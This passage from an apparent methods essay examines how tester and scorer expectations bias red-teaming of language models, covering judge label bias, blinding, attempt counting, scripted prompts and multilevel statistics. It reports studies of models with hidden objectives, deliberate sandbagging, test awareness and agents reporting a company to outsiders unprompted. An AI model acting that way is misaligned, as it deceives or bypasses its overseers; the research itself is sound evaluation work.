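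Telling the judge a model's name comes closer to creating an expectation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Saraf and colleagues had three commercial models score blog posts under true and false labels. The name Claude raised the scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Chae and colleagues treated a model's reputation as a complication because they wanted to know whether models favour their own work. Reputation matters for red teaming because Ana's suspicion of the chatbot is the same kind of belief.

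In their own experiment, Chae and colleagues avoided names and writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rated sets on a seven-point scale. A set scored 0.43 points higher when the instructions described it as the judge's "own selection" than when they attributed it to "another language model". Whether the judge had really chosen the set made no detectable difference. A second experiment with research proposals found a smaller shift of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised ratings for novelty but slightly lowered those for feasibility. Developers who use a model to judge its own answers might therefore do better not to tell it who wrote them.

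Label effects vary widely in size. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) asked models to choose between two summaries by the same language model, one of them falsely labelled as the work of an older kind of program. Adding the labels moved between 29% and 51% of decisions towards the summary that the label favoured. But in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), telling models that a person or a language model had written a statement changed their agreement with it by less than 1%. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge choosing between two similar summaries can use the label to break the tie. Red-team scorers usually judge one answer at a time, so a label may have little effect on clear cases and more on borderline ones, as the consequences did in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues.

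*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people, like model judges, trusted the same content more when it was labelled as human-written. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were more easily taken in by faulty arguments labelled as written by a human, with or without AI help, while the judgements of three language models stayed fairly stable. Replacing human scorers with a model might therefore reduce this bias in some tasks, but the other experiments show it wouldn't reliably remove it.

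None of these experiments gave human scorers red-team transcripts and varied what the scorers believed about the model or the attack. How much such beliefs affect scores is unknown, although the experiment would be cheap to run on existing transcripts.

### Blinded assessors in medicine and biology

Medicine has much more experience with this problem, because doctors often have to judge whether a patient has improved while knowing which treatment the patient received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, in nearly all cases on the same patients. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios (the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it) were on average 36% more favourable to the treatment, with a 95% confidence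 interval from 4% to 57%.

In the median trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed this difference. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials with data on agreement. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but only 18% fewer among controls. In a red-team comparison of two models, a scorer who is more lenient with the favourite may rank them incorrectly, even if equal leniency might have left the ranking correct.

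Biologists have found a similar pattern with a less direct method. In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) compared 83 pairs of evolutionary biology experiments on similar questions, with one blinded and one unblinded experiment in each pair. The unblinded experiment reported the larger effect in 53 pairs, and unblinded effects were about 27% larger on average. But the unblinded experiments also tended to have fewer subjects, and small studies are often published only if they find a large effect. When Holman and colleagues searched thousands of other papers by computer, unblinded papers had a higher proportion of statistically significant results, but the exact p-values showed no clear difference.

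A much larger medical study, MetaBLIND, found no average effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of the same treatments that did not. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio between unblinded and blinded odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. The 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 1.18, which is compatible with an average exaggeration of 14% but not 36%. Hróbjartsson, who had led the earlier review, was one of the researchers and co-authored a paper describing the result as surprising.

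The two medical studies made different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors' verdicts within the same trial, so little besides the assessor could explain a difference. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which may also differ in their patients and in how strictly they controlled the treatment. Comparing separate trials could hide a real bias if trials run under everyday conditions blind their assessors less often and also find weaker effects. However, few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, found the same split. The certainty of its evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits was low for comparisons between trials and moderate for comparisons within trials.

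Red teamers look for harm, and expectation may affect judgments of harm differently from judgments of other outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials with and without blinded assessors and found no difference, on average, in recorded side effects, even for subjective outcomes. Perhaps assessors who hope that a drug works have no particular expectation about its side effects. A red teamer often has a specific harm in mind, so this result may not apply to red teaming.

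This disagreement is a good reason not to borrow a correction from medicine, such as taking a third off every rate from an unblinded scorer. In the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed, the bias varied widely and sometimes went the other way. Red teamers can measure their own bias, because a transcript doesn't change between readings as a patient might. One scorer can read it with the model's name and another without, which is the more trustworthy of the two comparisons. Moustgaard and colleagues recommended that trials keep blinding their assessors where feasible, despite their own result. Blinding is at least as well justified for transcripts, where hiding a name usually takes little effort.

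### Counting attempts

Even when every response is scored correctly, the success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Suppose Ana asks about the same drug in five slightly different ways, and only the fifth question gets dangerous advice. She could report one success in five attempts, or she could treat the five questions as a single attempt that achieved its goal and report one success in one.

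Published success rates usually count goals, but they differ in how many tries each goal gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and its rival on 31%. The first method had picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the second had produced a single reply. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

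1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

A method can appear far better simply because it gets more attempts. To see how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from an earlier study and sent each one 50 times to the model Llama 2, at a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best elaborate attack in the earlier study had reached 88% on this model, although with a different judge.

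Beyer and colleagues point out that each additional try also creates another chance of a false positive. If a model never fails but the scorer wrongly flags 2% of its answers, 50 tries will produce at least one apparent success for 64% of requests. With a false-positive rate of 6%, the figure is 95%. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A scorer who keeps making the same mistake about the same requests will inflate the rate less. Beyer and colleagues advise checking successes by hand, especially when an attack gets many tries.

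A tester who persists longer where she expects failures can also distort a comparison between models. If Ana allows herself twenty tries per question with a model she distrusts and five with one she trusts, and both models fail on 5% of tries, she will get a failure on 64% of questions with the first model and 23% with the second.

Testers can also produce a false failure rate by choosing when to stop. Holman and colleagues warn that researchers who aren't blinded can watch the results come in and stop once they like what they see. Suppose many testers each stop at the model's first failure and report one failure out of the number of conversations they held. If the true rate is 5%, their reported rates will average about 16%, because a few testers will see a failure in their first or second conversation and report 100% or 50%. Dividing the testers' total failures by their total conversations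 would give about 5%, but this is possible only if everyone has recorded the conversations without failures.

### Choosing which transcripts to publish

A report on 1,000 conversations may print only five of them. If the report claims only that a failure can occur, one genuine example is enough, and it makes sense to print the clearest. But readers may also use the printed transcripts to judge whether the scoring was sound, and the clearest failures are the least useful for that.

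Of the 1,000 answers, the suspicious scorer in the table would flag 102, of which 57 are acceptable. Five flagged answers chosen at random would include about three acceptable ones. If the team instead prints the five most convincing, probably none of them will be acceptable, so a reader who checks all five will find no errors and may accept a rate of 10.2%, twice the true one. The team may do this without intending to mislead, because if it already believes that the model is unsafe, those five may seem typical.

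A team that trusts the model can make the opposite mistake by deciding that a shocking answer was a technical fault and leaving it out. If the team excludes 10 of the 50 failures and doesn't look for faults among the passes, it will report a failure rate of 4% instead of the true 5%. This mistake is easier to make when the team knows which model gave the answer. Holman and colleagues similarly note that blinding makes it harder for researchers to drop inconvenient data points.

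If a report printed a few randomly chosen passes and failures alongside its striking cases, readers could look for both false positives and false negatives. Five passes and five failures would be too few to estimate a false-positive rate of 2% or even 6%, so checking the reported rate would require many more transcripts, including unremarkable ones.

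## Scripted prompts and blinding

Before a test begins, organisers can limit expectancy effects by writing some or all of the prompts, which leaves the tester fewer choices. They can also blind testers, scorers or the model by withholding information that could create an expectation.

### From free exploration to a fixed script

Scripting is a matter of degree. The table shows four levels, using the medical chatbot as an example.

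| Level | What the organiser fixes | What the tester still decides | What the exercise may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | The goal, such as finding dangerous advice | Subject, wording and when to stop | Subjects that no tester thinks of |
| Parameterised instructions | The subject, the type of user and the amount of pressure | Wording and follow-up questions | Failures outside the listed categories |
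| Fixed opening turns | The first messages, word for word | Everything after the opening | Failures that need a different opening |
| Fully fixed prompts | Every message | Nothing | Failures that appear only if someone reacts to the model's replies |

Parameterised instructions would have made Carla and Dan cover children's doses, drug interactions and pregnancy equally, whatever they suspected. A fixed opening would have stopped Ana from starting with an accusation, though she could still have made one in her second message. Fully fixed prompts remove the tester's influence on the conversation, but they suit single questions better than long exchanges. If the third message thanks the chatbot for recommending a dose when it has just refused to, the conversation stops making sense.

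The effect of narrower instructions depends on the type of harm. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, moving from a broad area of harm to one specific harm reduced the automated attacker's success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for harms to people's autonomy, but raised it from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm. These rates don't measure the variety of failures found, which a narrow script seems more likely to reduce.

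Briefings that explicitly defined the harm had a success rate of 15.1%, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. This is weak evidence, because the definitions came with particular source briefings. If the pattern is real, organisers could give the definition to the scorers, who need it, and leave it out of the testers' instructions.

### Neutral and opposed versions of a script

A fixed script preserves its author's expectation in every run. If Ana writes forty leading questions and a program sends each one a thousand times, the failure rate will be very precise, but it will apply only to Ana's leading questions.

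One remedy is to write each prompt in several versions. For the question about blood pressure tablets, a neutral version asks whether stopping is safe. One leading version comes from a patient who hopes to hear that it is, and the other from a patient who thinks stopping would be reckless. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice in 10% of neutral conversations, 22% of those that lean towards stopping and 4% of those that lean against it. Reporting all three rates shows readers how much the wording matters. The average of the two leading rates is 13%, which differs from the neutral rate because the two suggestions need not be equally strong.

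Testers can also write different versions of a scenario, as Anthropic did with Petri, a tool it released in October 2025 in which one language model tests another. In the scenario, an agent working for a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing and could report it to outsiders. Across seven models, the original scenario produced the most whistleblowing or close to it, and removing the explicit statement that the agent was free to act generally reduced whistleblowing the most. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Removing a cue makes the scenario more neutral, while an opposed version would tell the agent to leave decisions about reporting to its manager.

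The same person may not write both leading versions equally well, so an organiser could ask someone who trusts the model to write one and someone who distrusts it to write the other. The organiser could then fix the wording before anyone sees a reply.

### STAR, a documented protocol

The most fully described protocol with parameterised instructions comes from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, used it to collect 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models in January 2024. A program generated each tester's instructions from up to five parameters:

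- the rule in the safety policy that the tester should get the model to break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- a use case to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chose freely but had to settle on before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

Testers then wrote their own messages. Weidinger and colleagues encouraged 10 to 15 turns but let testers decide when to end the conversation. Afterwards, testers recorded whether they thought the model had broken the rule.

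Two other people rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations for the rules in their fields. For attacks on a demographic group, the protocol called for annotators from that group. When two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate rating. These arbitrators usually weighed the arguments instead of just picking a side, but they had already read two opinions, so they could not form an independent first impression.

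The instructions spread attacks fairly evenly across the demographic groups, except for a few groups from which Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit enough people. This let them detect failures that would be hard to see in an exercise without such instructions. The effects of race and gender on the model's tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes were not additive (*p* = .004 for hate speech and .016 for stereotypes). The model was more likely to produce them about some groups of non-White women, but not others.

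Weidinger and colleagues also compared the subjects of their conversations with those in two more open-ended exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. A program sorted samples of the conversations into twenty themes. The three most common themes accounted for 56% of the STAR sample, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR's most common themes were gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, much as its instructions intended. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage, but their counts support the weaker conclusion that parameterised instructions steered testers well without spreading them over more themes.

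The paper reports inconsistent figures on matching annotators to the targeted group. The text gives the share of cases in which annotators found a broken rule as 45% for those from the group and 30% for others, but a table gives 39% for the others. The table also gives the others 41% on both hate speech and stereotypes, which cannot average to 39%. The gap between the two sets of annotators was 9 points for hate speech and 3 points for stereotypes, and only the first was statistically significant. Annotators from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. They may have recognised harm that others missed, so a difference between the two sets does not show that either was biased.

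Matching the attackers made no significant difference to their success, and it may distress them. In a later study, Kim and colleagues asked students to provoke stereotypes about their own group. The task increased participants' distress and reduced their collective self-esteem, and some described shame or a pounding heart. Annotators from a targeted group have to read similar material, so matching only the annotators may not avoid these harms.

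STAR limits several effects of a tester's expectations by assigning the rule and the target and having other people provide the ratings. But testers still choose the words, react to replies and decide when to stop, and the protocol does not vary what they believe about the model.

### Keeping testers from knowing the model

Organisers can hide a model's name, version and safety training from testers, as well as other testers' results. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants attacked agents based on 13 models. The website gave the models different false names for each participant, so announcing online that "model C" was easy would not have helped the others. It listed the models alphabetically by false name and selected the first by default, which made the default effectively random.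 The models at DEF CON's 2023 exercise were also anonymous, according to CyberScoop.

Hiding model names prevents testers from starting with an opinion of a model, but they can form one after a few replies. Participants in the 2026 contest could switch between models freely, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some of that variation could come from differences in who kept attacking which model, though most models attracted a similar number of participants. Assigning participants to models and fixing the number of attempts would reduce this problem, but would also stop a skilled attacker from following a promising lead.

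Blinding also prevents testers from deliberately checking whether a version's old faults have returned, because they don't know which version they are testing. Organisers could run the blinded test first, then reveal the version and let testers look for known faults, counting the two sets of results separately.

Even when the website hides a model's identity, the model may name itself or its style may give it away. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 other models and asked which company's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from any of the other eight companies. A test that compares a famous company's model with a less familiar one may therefore be blind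 only for the less familiar model.

A tester can identify a model by asking it questions. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and counted how often each model gave each answer. Forty answers were enough to pick out the right model 92.5% of the time. Giving the model a short system prompt, such as a new name and a friendly manner, reduced accuracy by only 6 to 16 percentage points in a test of fourteen models. Human testers are unlikely to identify a model this way by accident, but an automated tester might. The study did not measure how well people recognise models from ordinary conversations.

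### Asking testers to guess

Medical researchers sometimes check blinding by asking patients or staff which treatment they think a patient received. Most trials never do, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. One common measure, Bang's blinding index, is calculated separately for each group:

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

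The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* gives an example from trials of a fertility procedure. Among 139 women who had the procedure, 89 guessed correctly, 18 guessed wrongly and 32 didn't know, for an index of 0.51. Among 139 who had a placebo, the numbers were 72, 40 and 27, for an index of 0.23. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* explains that researchers often treat values up to 0.30 as successful blinding. By that standard, blinding failed for the women who had the procedure and succeeded for those who had the placebo.

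In red teaming, a tester's correct guess at the end of a test about which model they tested is hard to interpret. A tester who has found ten failures will naturally guess the weaker model, even if nothing revealed its name. Organisers should therefore ask testers for a guess and their reasons before the first message, after a few replies and at the end. Asking may encourage testers to speculate, so organisers could put the early question only to a random half. The fertility researchers also randomly assigned women to guess early or late.

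### Keeping scorers from knowing the condition

Scorers should not know which model gave an answer, what the tester's briefing said or whether the tester thought the attack had worked. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical procedure that removes model-specific formatting and stylistic cues where possible, gives each answer a neutral label and shuffles the answers separately for each judge. Red teams need to be careful about removing formatting, because a bold warning at the top of an answer may be part of what makes it safe.

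Hiding a model's name may not remove a bias that comes from the answer itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked medical answers that included their own. They favoured their own answers by an average of 1.24 places when names were hidden, and by 0.09 places less when names were shown. The judges may have recognised their own style or preferred the kind of answer they would give. *PieArena* (2026), which used blinded negotiation transcripts, found much smaller effects when the judge came from the same family as the model being judged, and these did not change the rankings. A judge from a family that is not in the test would avoid the most obvious form of this bias.

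Scoring instructions can also introduce an expectation. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that an audit of its own method found that the judges' prompt included an expected score range based on average human scores. The models' scores were to be compared with those same averages, so the comparison was partly circular. The researchers removed only the expected range from the prompt and had the same judges rescore the same answers. Red-team organisers could check their scoring prompts for similar hints, such as a description of the model as vulnerable.

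A transcript can still reveal the testers' condition. If one group makes more accusations, an attentive scorer will notice. Removing the testers' messages would often make the replies impossible to judge, so one compromise is to show the scorer each reply with a neutral summary of the request, and then compare the verdict with one based on the full conversation.

### Keeping the hypothesis from the model

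Scenario designers should also keep the hypothesis out of instructions, file names and other material that the model can read. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests less obvious. Researchers replaced vague settings with specific names and places, removed mentions of a lack of supervision, and made opportunities to misbehave less prominent. They also added a classifier that returned implausible messages to the testing model for rewriting before they were sent. Together these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

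Some models also took less unprompted initiative after these changes. The researchers read the transcripts and found that models sometimes missed or ignored the subtler opportunities, which probably explains the drop. Anyone who makes a test more realistic therefore needs to check that the model noticed the chance to misbehave before crediting it with behaving well.

Hiding an experiment's design from a model can also create confounds, differences other than the one the researcher meant to test. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper who sees one of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. Raising the price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. The simulated shoppers' willingness to buy first rose with the price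 and then fell, whereas in a survey of about 1,000 people it fell steadily.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the design, including that the price is random. This reduced prediction errors by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. However, the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, which may explain some of the improvement.

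Gui and Toubia's objection also applies to red teaming. If a tester changes "I'm a patient" to "I'm a nurse", the model may also assume a different setting, purpose or level of supervision. Their remedy, telling the model about the experimental design, is mostly unsuitable for red teaming. It works for them because they want to predict what people would do, but a red teamer wants to see the model's own behaviour, which may change if the model knows it is in an experiment.

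A better option for red teamers is to state the important background in both versions, so that the patient and the nurse ask about the same drug and dose for the same person. But the model can then give the stated background too much weight. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, as if only price mattered.

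### Measuring the expectation as well as the model

Blinding is meant to remove a tester's expectation, but an organiser may want to measure its effect. Harris and Rosenthal point out that an experimenter's expectation could also explain a result, and that because it is a systematic bias, more data will not average it away. Rosenthal's expectancy control design addresses this by varying the expectation independently of the variable under study. In a 1966 example, Burnham gave some rats brain lesions and others sham surgery, then gave the testers incorrect labels for half the animals.

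For red teaming, suppose an organiser has a weak model and a strong one. The organiser randomly assigns testers to one of four groups, each with one model and one description of it. These are invented success rates for their attacks:

| | Testers hear that the model is weak | Testers hear that the model is robust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| Strong model | 18% | 10% | 14% |
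| Average | 24% | 16% | |

An ordinary comparison uses accurate descriptions, so it finds a gap of 20 points (30% − 10%). The full table shows that 12 of those points come from the difference between the models (26 − 14) and 8 from the testers' expectations (24 − 16). With the descriptions reversed, the gap would be only 4 points (22 − 18), because the effect of expectation would be subtracted from the difference between the models. If that effect were larger than 12 points, testers with reversed descriptions would rank the models in the wrong order.

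The averages can hide a difference in how much the description affects each model's rate. Rates of 30% and 18% for the weak model and 14% and 10% for the strong one would also divide the gap into 12 points for the model and 8 for the description. But the description would change the weak model's rate by 12 points and the strong model's by only 4. The organiser should therefore report all four rates. Adding two groups of testers who are told nothing about the model's strength would show whether calling a model weak raises the rate or calling it robust lowers it.

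To find out where the 8 points came from, the organiser could ask blinded scorers to rate all the transcripts again, as in the example of Ana and Ben. A program could also send every tester's opening message to both models, which would show whether testers who expected a weak model had written more effective openings.

The descriptions might fail to change what testers expect. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told people that an AI would either help or hinder them in a letter-recognition task, although there was no AI. Participants expected to do well either way, and a second study confirmed that negative descriptions did not change their expectations. This is another reason to measure testers' expectations before the first message.

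Giving half the testers false information may also damage their trust in the organiser. The organiser could instead give both groups true but selective information. One group could read about three real failures of the model and the other about three attacks it resisted. This would avoid lying to the testers, but it would probably create weaker expectations.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on red teamers, though Feffer and colleagues hope that their simulations will lead to studies with people. The number of testers needed would depend mainly on how much testers differ from one another.

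### Blind auditing games

Auditing games resemble a blinded design in one respect, because the organisers know the right answer and the testers do not. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model to pursue it, and three of them found it. But the game had no harmless model for comparison, so a team that assumed from the start that something was wrong would have been right.

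In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately performed below their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and a referee enforced the rules. The groups had first played a practice game, partly to check that no information was leaking between them.

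After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Labelling every model harmless would have classified three correctly. In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

The investigators often took harmless oddities as evidence of wrongdoing, perhaps because they expected to find it. But the other team had designed those oddities to mislead them. Taylor and colleagues also had only one investigating team, so they couldn't compare it with a team that had a different expectation or estimate how often such mistakes would occur. Still, the mistakes show why a test of red teamers should include models without the suspected fault.

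After the game, the two teams tried more methods together, now knowing the answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that success at this stage is not strong evidence that a method would have worked in the blinded game. A red team that develops a new attack or scoring rule after learning which model is weak should likewise try it on new models before relying on it.

### Automated auditors

Programs such as Petri replace the human tester with a language model, called an auditor. Researchers write a short description of what they want to investigate, the auditor plays the users and simulates the tools, and another model scores the conversation. This removes the effects of a human tester's fatigue or worry about disappointing an employer. The same auditor can also test every model, which removes differences between testers. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet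 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

However, the auditor learns from the description what to look for. Anthropic found that when descriptions were vague, auditors filled the gaps in unrealistic ways. It advises testing drafts on several models, sometimes including an older one that misbehaves more readily, to see whether the scenario can bring out the behaviour. This is sensible for finding failures, but it favours scenarios that produce them. Anthropic says that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the "largely arbitrary" number of scenarios that could plausibly bring out the behaviour.

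In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that ready-made scenarios direct an investigation. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator try to identify the behaviour. The investigator knew that there was something to find, but not what, and could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 30.9% when it could also read the results of Petri's standard scenarios.

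The effect varied by behaviour. When models deferred too much to users, the investigator identified the problem in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri results and in 17 without them. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 without the results to 37 with them. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the standard scenarios concentrate on a narrow range of situations, mostly high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. The Petri results may have drawn the investigator's attention to those situations and away from animals.

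Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the investigator would report one in an ordinary model. Researchers could measure this directly by adding ordinary models. They could also run the expectancy control design on the auditor by changing one sentence in its instructions to describe the target as either weak or robust. This would not require deceiving people, though the results might not apply to human testers.

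## Multiple testers and replication

If Ana alone holds 1,000 conversations with the medical chatbot, nobody can separate the effects of her habits from the model's usual behavior. Fifty testers holding twenty conversations each will differ in skill, phrasing and expectations, and some of those differences will cancel out. How much this helps depends on how similar each tester's conversations are to one another and on whether the testers all expect the same thing.

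### The design effect

One tester's conversations with a model aren't independent, because the tester brings the same suspicions, favourite subjects and turns of phrase to all of them. A tester who has already found many failures is more likely to find one in the next conversation than a new tester is in their first. That next conversation therefore adds less information about the model than a new tester's would.

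Survey researchers have the same problem with interviewers, and measure it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

In red teaming, *m* is the number of conversations per tester and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same tester. A *ρ* of 0 means that a tester's conversations are no more alike than conversations by different testers, and a *ρ* of 1 means that all of a tester's conversations have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent conversations that would estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

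Suppose *ρ* is 0.05 and five testers hold 200 conversations each. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or 10.95, so their 1,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 91. With fifty testers holding twenty each, the design effect is 1.95 and the effective sample size is about 513. If the failure rate is 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points with five testers and 2.6 with fifty. An analyst who treated the conversations as independent would report 1.9 in both cases. More conversations from the same five testers would barely help, because their effective sample size can never exceed 5/0.05, or 100.

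There seems to be no published estimate of *ρ* for red teamers, so surveys offer the nearest comparison. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* (Footman, 2021) notes that interviewers usually account for 1% to 12% of the variation in answers to face-to-face surveys, and mostly for less than 2%. When interviewers asked women whether they had ever ended a pregnancy, the interviewers' share of the variation ranged from 7% in Côte d'Ivoire to 24% in Nigeria. Some of that share may reflect real differences between places, because each interviewer worked in one area. The table shows what such values would mean for 1,000 red-team conversations.

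| *ρ* | Effective sample with five testers | Effective sample with fifty testers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 201 | 725 |
| 0.05 | 91 | 513 |
| 0.24 | 21 | 180 |

Red teamers may well have a higher *ρ* than most interviewers, who all read out the same questions. The formula also assumes that each tester holds the same number of conversations. If a few testers hold most of them, as in Anthropic's crowd exercise, the effective sample is even smaller.

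### What more testers cannot fix

Suppose that testers with no expectation would find failures in 10% of conversations. All the testers in an exercise have read the same alarming article about the chatbot, which raises the rate they find by an average of 6 points, to 16%. Individual differences move each tester's rate up or down by about 7 points. The average for five testers will typically differ from 16% by about 3 points, and the average for fifty by about 1 point. Hiring more testers therefore brings the average closer to 16% but doesn't remove the 6-point error caused by the article.

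The design effect does not capture this, because *ρ* measures only how much testers differ from each other. If the article influenced all testers equally and they were otherwise alike, *ρ* would be zero and the results would look very reliable.

Separate teams can share an expectation too. Before Terrace reported his doubts about Nim in 1979, Allen and Beatrix Gardner reported that their chimpanzee Washoe had learned 132 signs, and Francine Patterson claimed, based on her work with the gorilla Koko, that language was no longer exclusive to humans. The researchers badly wanted apes to have language and had few safeguards against bias, as Summerfield and colleagues point out, so the teams' apparent agreement may have reflected a shared hope. Terrace had that hope too, and once imagined taking Nim to Africa as an interpreter, but he changed his mind because of his recordings.

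### Testers with different expectations

An organiser can detect the effect of testers' expectations by making sure that those expectations differ. In the walking experiment by Doyen and colleagues, hidden sensors timed people at an average of 6.75 seconds when their experimenters expected slow walking and 6.04 seconds when they expected fast walking, averaged over both sets of words. If all ten experimenters had expected slow walking, there would have been no faster group for comparison.

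The simplest way to check for expectancy effects in red teaming is to recruit some testers who trust the model and some who distrust it, and ask each to predict the failure rate before sending the first message. If both groups find similar rates, their expectations probably made little difference. If the rates differ, the reason is less clear, because people who distrust a model may also be more experienced at attacking it. Averaging the two groups' rates doesn't solve this, because one group's expectations may have a stronger effect than the other's.

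Assigning expectations at random, as in the expectancy control design, removes that ambiguity but requires many testers. Suppose the overall failure rate is 20%, *ρ* is 0.05, and the expectation changes the rate by 8 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, an organiser would need about 39 testers in each group if each tester held 20 conversations, and still about 22 if each held 200.

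People who disagree can also design a test together, which researchers call adversarial collaboration. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, used this method to repeat an experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem that had seemed to show that people can sense the future. Participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the correct side at random only after each guess. A panel of 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it reviewed the plan twice and agreed that it was sound. Participants at several laboratories then guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, compared with 53.07% in Bem's experiment and the 50% expected by chance.

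Because the panel had agreed beforehand, it was harder for either side to blame the method afterwards. The teams that disagreed about shutdown resistance could have done the same by agreeing on one set of instructions before testing. But adversarial collaboration takes time, and two sides can still share an assumption that neither thinks to question.

### A statistical model for testers, prompts and models

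When several testers use the same opening prompts on several language models, an analyst can estimate the separate contribution of each with a multilevel model. A simple version is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c*ₖ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ

*u*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, *σ*ᵤ²), *v*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, *σ*ᵥ²)

where *p* is the probability of a failure when tester *j* opens with prompt *i* on language model *k*. The left side of the top line is the log-odds of failure, a scale on which the effects can be added without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The term *c*ₖ is the language model's level with an average tester and an average prompt. The other two terms are the adjustments for this tester and this prompt. The second line assumes that these adjustments follow bell curves centred on zero, whose widths the analyst estimates from the data.

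For example, a failure rate of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. A tester with an adjustment of +0.8 would raise this to −1.4, or about 20%. If that tester used a prompt with an adjustment of −0.5, the result would be −1.9, or about 13%.

Partial pooling moves the estimated failure rate for each tester towards the average for the others, especially when the tester has had few conversations. If a tester has found three failures in four conversations, the estimate moves a long way from 75%. It would move much less if the tester had found 75 failures in a hundred conversations.

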